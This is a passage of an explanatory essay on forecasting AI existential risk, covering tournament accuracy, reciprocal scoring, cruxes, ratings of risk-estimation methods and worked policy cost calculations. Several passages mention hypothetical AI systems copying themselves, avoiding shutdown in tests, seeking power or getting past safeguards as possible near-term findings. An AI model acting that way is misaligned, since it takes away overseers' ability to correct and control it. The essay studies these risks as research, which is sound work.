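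Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

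The largest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
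| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four outcomes favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of between two and four. If the outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to one. The true ratio is much lower, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four. The outcomes also concern how fast AI improves, which is only part of the dispute about extinction. In the earlier survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI rose only to 1% when they supposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070.

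The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Which group appears to forecast better therefore depends on whether the comparison uses the AI questions or these climate questions.

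Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the existing trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. It is hard to learn about extinction from these scores, because a rule that assumes no change would also give extinction a probability of zero and would keep its good record until extinction occurred.

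The most direct test was whether participants with better short-run accuracy gave higher or lower estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Risk estimates varied widely, so differences in accuracy could have explained some of the disagreement. Among the AI experts, a quarter put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more. But a correlation near zero does not prove that skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions measure skill imperfectly. Suppose skill has a true correlation of 0.3 with risk estimates, but only a quarter of the variance in people's scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that could be distinguished from chance with 169 people. A moderate link could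 therefore have gone undetected, though a strong one probably would have shown up.

### Asking a panel again

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It plans to run the panel for three years. The panel's experts have also underestimated AI in at least one case so far.

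In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score an AI system would achieve on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter notes that this was only five of 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The scores may therefore overstate the jump in ability, although the forecast was still too low.

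Another forecast, from the spring of 2026, may also turn out too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about how long the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success would become by the end of the year, measured by the time they take a skilled person. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

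In the same survey, FRI again asked how much AI will matter by 2040, a question it had first asked about nine months earlier. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale that ranks credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so changes in their average cannot come from changes in who took part.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
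|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

The gap between the groups fell by about half, although 74% of people stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. The two groups also gave similar median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, supposing that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. In the XPT, which used a different definition and different experts, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'.

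This apparent convergence is about how much AI will change society, which is a separate question from whether it will cause extinction. Electricity changed society without threatening to end it, so two people who both put AI at level 9 could still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of a hundred. Participants in the XPT argued for months without converging in this way, and perhaps visible progress in AI has persuaded people instead.

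The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the next survey, which included questions on a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, either from any cause or directly from AI, and on smaller harms from AI and financial losses from cybercrime. The smaller events could happen often enough to score forecasts of them. A good record on them would be more relevant than one on benchmark results, because they are closer to the disputed catastrophe, but it still would not show who is right about the step from a limited harm to an unlimited one.

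### Rewarding forecasts of other people's forecasts

The XPT could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so it rewarded participants partly for guessing one another's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can work. Organisers divide good forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

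The hope is that people can best guess what other careful people will say by working out the true answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, a choice people converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

Karger and colleagues show how rewarding forecasters for agreeing could go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable once all three give it, because anyone who changes theirs alone loses the prize. Serious modelling is the only stable choice if everyone knows that at least one of them always does it, and if those who do it can expect one another to reach the same answer.

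The second condition is doubtful for extinction. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters worked on the question for months, and their estimates of the risk from AI still differed by a factor of about eight. Someone who tries to predict the other group's estimate has to judge what its members believe, and more research on AI may not help with that.

In the first of two tests, 1,284 people recruited online made predictions about four weeks ahead on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, a second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third would receive prizes at random. On the main measure, which compared each person's central forecast with the outcome, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a measure that also counted the range people gave around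 their central forecast, the first group did slightly better than the second.

That is good evidence that the method makes people try harder when they can find useful information. Most careful people who look at weather reports and oil prices reach similar answers, so predicting the panel's answers was nearly the same task as predicting the outcome.

The second test was closer to the method's intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody could observe most of these outcomes, because the government would not carry out every policy on its own across the country. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

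The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could be checked. The median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. Just under 379,000 people died in 2020, and nearly 317,000, almost three times the forecast for the full year, had died in 2021 by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right, because an error in total deaths need not change which policy saves more lives. Later studies support parts of it, such as the low positions of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. They give weaker support to the top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, although the forecasters considered a stricter version than most states tried.

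Independent teams can therefore agree without being right. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who thinks the others are biased has a reason to copy the bias. They expect this to be rare if all the forecasters have strong records, because such forecasters tend to be well calibrated. But it is disputed whether calibration on other subjects is relevant to forecasts of extinction.

Their mathematical model can show how strong the incentive is. Each forecaster cares both about being right and about matching the others. If the two aims have weights α and π, and she believes the answer is x but expects the others to say m, her best report is

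(αx + πm) / (α + π)

When everyone's errors are independent and centred on the truth, a forecaster has no reason to expect the others' estimates to differ from her own, so she reports what she believes. Suppose instead that she thinks the risk is 1%, expects the others to say 5%, and gives four times as much weight to matching them as to reporting her own belief. She should then report 4.2%. If her doubts about the others were justified, the tournament loses most of the information she could have added.

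After the Covid-19 tournament, 12 of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported answers that differed from their beliefs, by an average of 15%. That is small compared with the disagreements about extinction, where a person might expect others to give an answer ten times higher than their own.

Forecasts of opinions are also easy to misread. For its first report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, but it presented the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. It corrected the error after readers pointed it out. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for rapid progress while believing that its probability is close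 to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a further problem for any repeat of the XPT, which is that participants can now look up the median estimates from 2022. If participants earn prizes by matching one another, those medians are the obvious starting point. Their estimates might then be closer together than in the first tournament, even if nobody had learned anything about extinction.

### Questions that would change people's minds

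Another approach is to look for near-term events that would change people's estimates of the distant risk. In a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens, such as extinction by 2100 if a certain AI failure occurs by 2030. A short-term question is useful if the answer would change someone's long-term estimate a lot and that person does not already know the answer.

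In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster named Eve gives AI doom a 3% chance and a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030 a 15% chance. Her estimate of doom would stay at 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the question about the attack has no value for her.

The Forecasting Research Institute used this idea in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, its 2023 study of worried people and sceptics. The participants searched for cruxes, the short-term questions that would most change their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The median pair's estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, and one of the best cruxes was expected to narrow that gap by 1.2 points when it resolved in 2030. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025)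 is the peer-reviewed version of the study.

That crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics found theoretical arguments for this danger unpersuasive but would take a real demonstration seriously. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if AI progressed for several more years without one.

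Even a good crux can leave a large gap between two people's estimates. In an invented example, A puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and B puts it at 0.1%. They agree on a test that will be over by 2030 and would change their estimates as follows.

| | Chance that the test finds danger | Estimate now | If it finds danger | If it does not | 
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 30% | 13.3% |
| B | 20% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

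B's estimate would triple after a bad result and halve after a good one, so B takes the test seriously. But A's estimate is now 200 times B's, and it would still be 100 times B's after a bad result and about 267 times after a good one. A bad result would also widen the gap from 19.9 to 29.7 percentage points, because A's estimate would rise by more points than B's.

Both people are consistent, since each one's two possible future estimates average out to the present one. Neither expects their own estimate to move in a particular direction, but each expects the other's to move closer to theirs. B thinks a good result has an 80% chance, so B expects A's estimate to fall on average from 20% to about 16.7%. A expects B's to rise on average from 0.1% to 0.15%. Two people who trust the same test can therefore each expect it to support their own side.

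An observer who initially trusts A and B equally would learn a little from the test about which of them understands AI better. A bad result is twice as probable under A's forecast as under B's, and a good result favours B by four to three. Either result would be stronger evidence than a century of survival, which gives a ratio of 1.2, and it would arrive by 2030. But it would be evidence about who forecast the test better, which is relevant to the catastrophe only if forecasting both takes the same understanding of AI.

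FRI had hoped for stronger cruxes, but notes that a large disagreement makes them unlikely, because two people who could be brought to agree by a single near-term question would probably disagree less to begin with. The two sides also cared about different questions. Those that mattered most to the worried group were mainly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help create lethal technologies or seek power in harmful ways. A result that changes one side's estimate may therefore not change the other's. Commonly debated topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were weak cruxes for both.

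Several questions together could be more informative than one. In its AI Conditional Trees project, FRI asks experts for chains of conditional forecasts and tries to arrange them in the most informative order. The first question in a tree might be whether AI systems avoid shutdown in tests by 2030. If they do, the next question could be whether developers find a reliable remedy. If not, it could be whether systems have become much more capable anyway. Each path ends with an estimate of the long-term risk given the answers along it.

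If ten questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, 60% of the original gap would be left. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because this calculation assumes that each answer provides new evidence. Findings that AI seeks power and that it can copy itself, for example, would probably come from similar systems, so forecasters would learn less from the second after seeing the first. The Forecasting Research Institute does not know how strongly its cruxes depend on one another.

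Conditional answers also require people to predict their own reactions. In 2025 METR and FRI ran a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress, and how it would affect society, given several hypothetical results. If one of these results occurs, researchers can ask the same people again and check whether their forecasts change as they said they would. Someone who said they would triple their estimate after a dangerous result, and then finds a reason not to, shows that their earlier estimate did not depend on that evidence in the way they claimed.

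### What 2030 can add

The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030, as will most of the questions from the 2023 study. The more the two groups' answers to a question differed, the more its result can show about which group forecasts better. Superforecasters and experts both predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then, so that result can't favour either group. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

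Forecasting records may also help test a way of reasoning. In the 2023 study, the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests testing whether people who trust these arguments forecast less accurately in general. A commenter on the study suggests that the groups differ because people who expect something unprecedented have to explain why history is a poor guide, while sceptics can point to history. If so, a person might rely on long arguments about AI and on ordinary records for everything else, and a test on other subjects would reveal little about their view of AI.

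Even if one group's forecasts prove clearly better by 2030, that group will have been right mainly about the early years of AI. Both groups in the study expected AI to exceed human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100, so the arrival of such AI will not show which group is right about what follows. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If this has not happened by 2045, the evidence will favour the sceptics by at most about two to one, because the worried group gave a later date an even chance.

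## Standards for judging estimates, and decisions made without a settled number

Forecasting records do not show whose estimate of existential risk is best, so some researchers have compared the methods behind the estimates. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel made an early attempt in 2013, which Rowe and Beard (2018) describe in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*.

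Tonn and Stiefel evaluated several ways to estimate the chance of human extinction, from one expert's reflection to a computer model that combines many possible paths to extinction. Their nine criteria included how much effort a method takes, how easily outsiders can see what went into it, whether scholars and policymakers would accept the results, and how accurate it has been in other contexts. They found strengths and weaknesses in every method and gave no overall ranking. They recommended using all the methods and showing the results to a panel of experts, who would give their own estimates.

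Rowe and Beard object that this ignores what each estimate was for, since authors do not always publish their best guess. The economist Nicholas Stern needed an extinction risk for his review of climate change, because the chance that future people will not exist is a reason to give less weight to benefits they would receive. According to Rowe and Beard, he chose a figure that gave the highest discount rate he thought defensible. They also report that Hellman understated the risk of nuclear war so that more people would take his estimate seriously. A panel given both figures without this background would not know that one was deliberately high and the other deliberately low.

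### Four criteria and ten methods

In their 2020 review, Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria. These were rigour (how well a method uses the little evidence available), uncertainty (whether it shows how unsure the answer is and helps to counter bias), accessibility (how easily a small research group could apply it) and utility (whether the results are credible and help people choose between policies). The table gives their ratings, which they republished in *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

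| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
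| One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as the Delphi method | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method does well on everything. Adapting a large model rates highest for quality, but it means using a model built to describe likely outcomes, such as a climate model, to study extreme ones. Only people who know the model thoroughly can do this safely.

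Researchers had mostly used the easier methods. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on an opinion given without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Nobody had yet applied a Bayesian network to existential risk.

Beard and colleagues also found that researchers kept repeating weak estimates when better ones existed. Several sources cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani as quantifying existential risk, but Pisani never published it and no copy is online. Other authors could have explained their reasoning or stated their uncertainty with little extra work. Beard and colleagues think many did not because they feared for their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes an author seem less credible and setting out each step gives critics something to attack.

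According to GCRI's summary of his reply, Seth Baum observed that the methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility tended to be the hardest to use. A rough calculation from the table supports this. If "very low" counts as 0 and "high" as 3, the three quality ratings average 0.6 for methods with high accessibility, 1.4 for medium, 1.9 for low and 3.0 for very low.

The trade-off between ease and quality may partly reflect which methods people choose to discuss. People would soon abandon a method that was both difficult and poor, and an easy method that gave excellent results would probably have replaced most of the others. The weighted surveys are an exception, rated low on both ease and quality.

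In *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept the trade-off but argue that the field could easily improve on both sides. Their original review gives examples of improvements that take little time. In one experiment, an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved people's forecasts, and a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are.

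### Ratings without outcomes

These ratings are informal judgments, and nobody can check them by seeing which methods produced accurate estimates of existential risk. The ratings have also changed. In their 2018 paper, Rowe and Beard rated relying on one person's opinion "high" for handling uncertainty. Two years later, Beard and colleagues rated it "very low". They also lowered extrapolation's rating for rigour from "high" to "low".

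The criteria had also changed somewhat. The 2018 paper rated methods partly on their ability to produce useful results when uncertainty is high, and an expert can always produce a number. The later review's criteria included whether a method helps people overcome bias. Both standards are reasonable, but no existential catastrophe had occurred between the two papers, so there was no outcome to show which set of ratings was better.

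In other fields, researchers can test a method's accuracy. In Roger Cooke's method, they ask experts some questions whose answers are known or easy to find, and give more weight to the experts who do well. Several studies found that this is more accurate than a simple average. But Beard and colleagues rate weighted surveys no higher than ordinary ones on any criterion, because nobody can test experts on existential catastrophes.

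Some checks can be made without knowing the outcome. For instance, one can test whether a set of estimates is consistent. The set might contain three experts' estimates of the chance that people build a superintelligent AI and the chance that it then causes extinction.

| Expert | AI is built | Extinction, if it is | Extinction by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
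| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The first two columns each have a median of 50%, and the product of these medians is 25%. The median of the experts' own totals is 9%. Each expert's answers are consistent, but a report that combined them could truthfully give either figure, so it should explain which one it used.

Another check is to ask the same people again. Bamber and Aspinall did this in a study of rising sea levels, questioning experts two years apart without showing them their first answers. Large changes may mean that an expert was guessing or had learned something in between. Stable answers don't prove accuracy, since someone who gives 5% for every danger would also pass this test.

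### Reasons the public can examine

A government may need a higher standard than a researcher does. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it restricts the open release of AI models, for example, it has to explain to those who lose money or opportunities why the sacrifice is necessary.

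They see three ways for a forecaster to justify a number to a sceptic. The first uses past cases, as car insurers do. The second uses a reliable theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a thief because he has worked out what the thief is looking for and where it might be. The third is to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a suitable reference class nor an adequate theory for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, it does not show whether people would lose control of the AI. Estimates must therefore rest on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They do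 not think forecasting records can justify these probabilities, partly because of their thought experiment about tail risks.

They object to governments using an unexplained probability of extinction to justify costly restrictions, which is a narrower objection than the essay's title suggests. They do not object to academic forecasts of existential risk, and think companies may find them useful. They also support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects for policy, provided that the question has a clear answer.

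Other critics also want more argument behind the numbers. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* says that anyone who assigns a substantial probability to a strong and initially implausible claim should argue for it at length, because people can almost always think of another unlikely claim with enormous stakes. *Democratising Risk* calls on scholars to state the moral and empirical assumptions in their risk analyses and to make judgments about risk more democratic.

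An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, defended explicit probabilities against criticism by Narayanan and Kapoor. The employee argued that people mean different things by words such as "negligible", and that giving numbers lets them see how far apart they are and keep a record of how their opinions change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, they gave 70%.

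The same defence gives an example about AI in which one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that a cyberattack using AI will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000 if that happened. The second sees an 80% chance of the attack, and would raise the estimate only from 10% to 10.2% if it happened. The two people therefore disagree about the next few years as well as the distant future.

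However, the first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe afterwards is 1 in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's total. This mistake supports using explicit numbers, because nobody could have found it if the person had called the risk "tiny" and said it would become "more worrying" after an attack.

But consistency is not a reason to believe an estimate. The second person's figures are consistent, yet a company that lost money because of them could still ask where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that numbers help people disagree clearly, as the defence shows, and still deny that the number alone entitles a government to act.

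Their principle may be less favourable to inaction than they suggest. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, and leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. But if a technology might kill people who never agreed to the danger, those people can also ask the government to justify its decision. Kent made a similar demand about particle colliders when he asked how small a risk must be before physicists may impose it on everyone else.

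### One programme, three estimates

Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion programme that would cut the risk that AI kills all eight billion people by a tenth. The cost and the effect are invented. The three estimates of the risk are the XPT medians for experts and superforecasters, and the median for members of the public who had seen examples of rare events.

The expected number of lives saved is 8 billion × risk × 1/10. Dividing $10 billion by that number gives the cost per life.

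| Risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 million | $420 |
| 0.38% | 3 million | $3,300 |
| 1 in 30 million | 27 | $375 million |

If the government is willing to spend up to $10 million to save a life, it should fund the programme whether it uses the experts' estimate or the superforecasters'. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, the programme costs far more than that per life saved.

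The programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 800,000, so the government only has to know whether the risk exceeds that threshold. Astronomers might be able to tell for a danger such as an asteroid strike. For AI, the median answers in the same survey were above or below the threshold depending on which question the researchers asked.

The threshold also depends on what else the money could buy. If the government could spend the same $10 billion on a health programme that saves a life for every $1,000, the AI programme would be the better choice only if the risk were above 1.25%. The experts' estimate is above that threshold, but the superforecasters' is below it.

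A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to fund the programme. If it refuses because it expects too little benefit, it is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 800,000, or as if the programme would remove much less than a tenth of it. Either way, its choice depends on an unstated probability that nobody else can question.

That does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because a government could think the programme worthwhile and still believe it has no right to impose the programme without better reasons. But their own essay shows how hard it is to avoid numbers. They say a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times higher than the level they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts that level at about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700. At that risk the programme would cost about $83,000 per life, so even an optimist by this standard should want the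 programme if it works.

### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

Policymakers do not have to ask for a single probability, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He accepts that expert judgment may be the best available evidence about AI catastrophes, and recommends additional tools for expressing uncertainty about them.

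The simplest alternative to a single number is a range. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate by Barrett and colleagues, who were 90% confident that the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was between 0.001% and 7%. The top of this range is 7,000 times the bottom.

Rowe and Beard warn that policymakers and journalists tend to treat the middle or one end of such a range as the prediction. The middle also depends on the scale used, since it is 3.5% on a linear scale but about 0.08% on a logarithmic one, which is less than one fortieth as high.

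Rowe and Beard argue that a danger that might be as high as 7% a year deserves more attention than one that experts know to be small. They disagree with those who see a wide range of estimates and ignore the risk because so little is known. But an upper bound can be high simply because nobody has studied the danger, so a high bound is a good reason to fund research but a weaker reason to fund protection.

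Beard and colleagues recommend reporting probability and confidence separately, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The panel uses one term for how likely something is and another for how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Two risks could both be "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%, with strong evidence for one and hardly any for the other. A policymaker could then treat them differently, although the panel's terms do not determine how.

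Imprecise probabilities leave some belief unassigned. In an example from Beard and colleagues, evidence about how well humans adapt to environmental change supports a 30% probability that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10% probability that it does not. The other 60% is uncommitted because this evidence does not favour either outcome. The probability of extinction could then be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how much of the uncommitted 60% is assigned to extinction.

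Several pieces of evidence can narrow the range. Suppose, as an invented addition, that evidence about new weapons gives 20% to survival and 20% to extinction, with 60% uncommitted. One common formula, Dempster's rule, multiplies the two sets of figures and removes the combinations that contradict each other:

- Support for extinction is (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.20.
- Support for survival is (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36.
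- The uncommitted part is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
- The contradictory part is (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.08.

Dividing the first three by the remaining 0.92 gives 22% for extinction, 39% for survival and 39% uncommitted. The range for extinction narrows from 10–70% to about 22–61%. Other people can see how much each piece of evidence contributed and change any part they disagree with. The rule assumes the pieces of evidence are independent, and somebody still has to choose the starting figures.

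The main objection to using a range of probabilities is that it can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that someone's probability for an event runs from 10% to 70%. One bet pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. A second bet pays $15 if the event does not happen and loses $10 if it does. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in the range, so the person could reasonably refuse each one. But taking both guarantees a profit of $5. The person can avoid this mistake by considering the bets together, but governments usually make decisions one at a time, often years apart.

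A range from 1 in 30 million to 3% includes both risks at which the government should pay for the $10 billion programme and risks at which it should not. The range describes the disagreement accurately, but the government still needs a rule for deciding whether to pay.

### Policies that work across the range

Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on their essay asks why governments should not also make sure that their policies help if the risk is high.

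Compare the $10 billion programme with a smaller measure that costs $100 million and removes a hundredth of the risk. Suppose the smaller measure also prevents ordinary cyberattacks, a benefit worth $150 million. The table shows the net benefit in lives, counting every $10 million of cost or benefit as one life.

| | Risk of 3% | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion programme | 24 million | 3 million | −973 |
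| $100 million measure | 2.4 million | 304,000 | 8 |

Only the smaller measure passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test, since it does some good at every level of risk. Its worst result is also better, so a government that aims to make the worst case as good as possible would choose it.

Another cautious rule is to limit regret, the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available. Choosing the large programme could lose at most 981 lives compared with the smaller measure, if the risk is tiny. Choosing the smaller measure could lose 21.6 million, if the risk is 3%, so this rule favours the large programme. Both rules avoid deciding which risk estimate is right, but they give opposite answers. If the government can afford both policies and their effects add together, it may not have to choose.

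The result also depends on which estimates the range includes. Without the estimate of 1 in 30 million, the large programme is better in every column. If the range includes a risk of zero, no policy can pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test unless its other benefits cover its cost. Sceptics can therefore make an expensive precaution fail the test by insisting on a low enough bottom estimate, and people who are worried can make it pass by leaving that estimate out.

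### Whether the programme removes a tenth

All these calculations assume that the programme removes a tenth of the risk, but nobody has measured its effect. If the risk is 3%, the programme would be worth its cost even if it removed only 1 part in 240,000 of that risk. If the risk is 0.38%, it would need to remove 1 part in 30,000. These figures make almost any programme that reduces the risk at all look worthwhile.

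The risk that the programme reduces is hard even to define for AI. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI with asteroids. Scientists can estimate how often asteroids would strike if people did nothing, and then ask how much a deflection programme would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems reliable and controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster would have to imagine AI becoming more capable while developers made no effort to control it, which is unrealistic.

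The programme could also make things worse, as the treaty did when it encouraged Japan's biological weapons programme. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. The first commenter replies that if the risk is as uncertain as they say, they cannot be confident about this either. They are comparing the risk with and without restrictions, so they need the same kind of justification they demand from others.

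Suppose the programme has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth. On average, it would then remove a fiftieth of the risk. If the risk is 3%, the cost per expected life saved rises from $420 to about $2,100, which is still cheap. If the chances are reversed, the programme spends $10 billion and increases expected deaths by 4.8 million.

In that case, a higher risk estimate is not a reason to support the programme. At 0.38%, the expected loss is about 600,000 lives, so people who worry most about AI have the most reason to oppose the programme.

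If a perfect test showed beforehand whether the programme would help or do harm, the government would run the programme only if it helped. At a risk of 3%, that would turn the expected loss of 4.8 million lives into an expected gain of 9.6 million. A real test would have to measure something short of extinction, such as how often AI systems get past a safeguard with and without the programme. The government would then have to judge whether a safeguard that works in the test would also work against a system capable of killing everyone.
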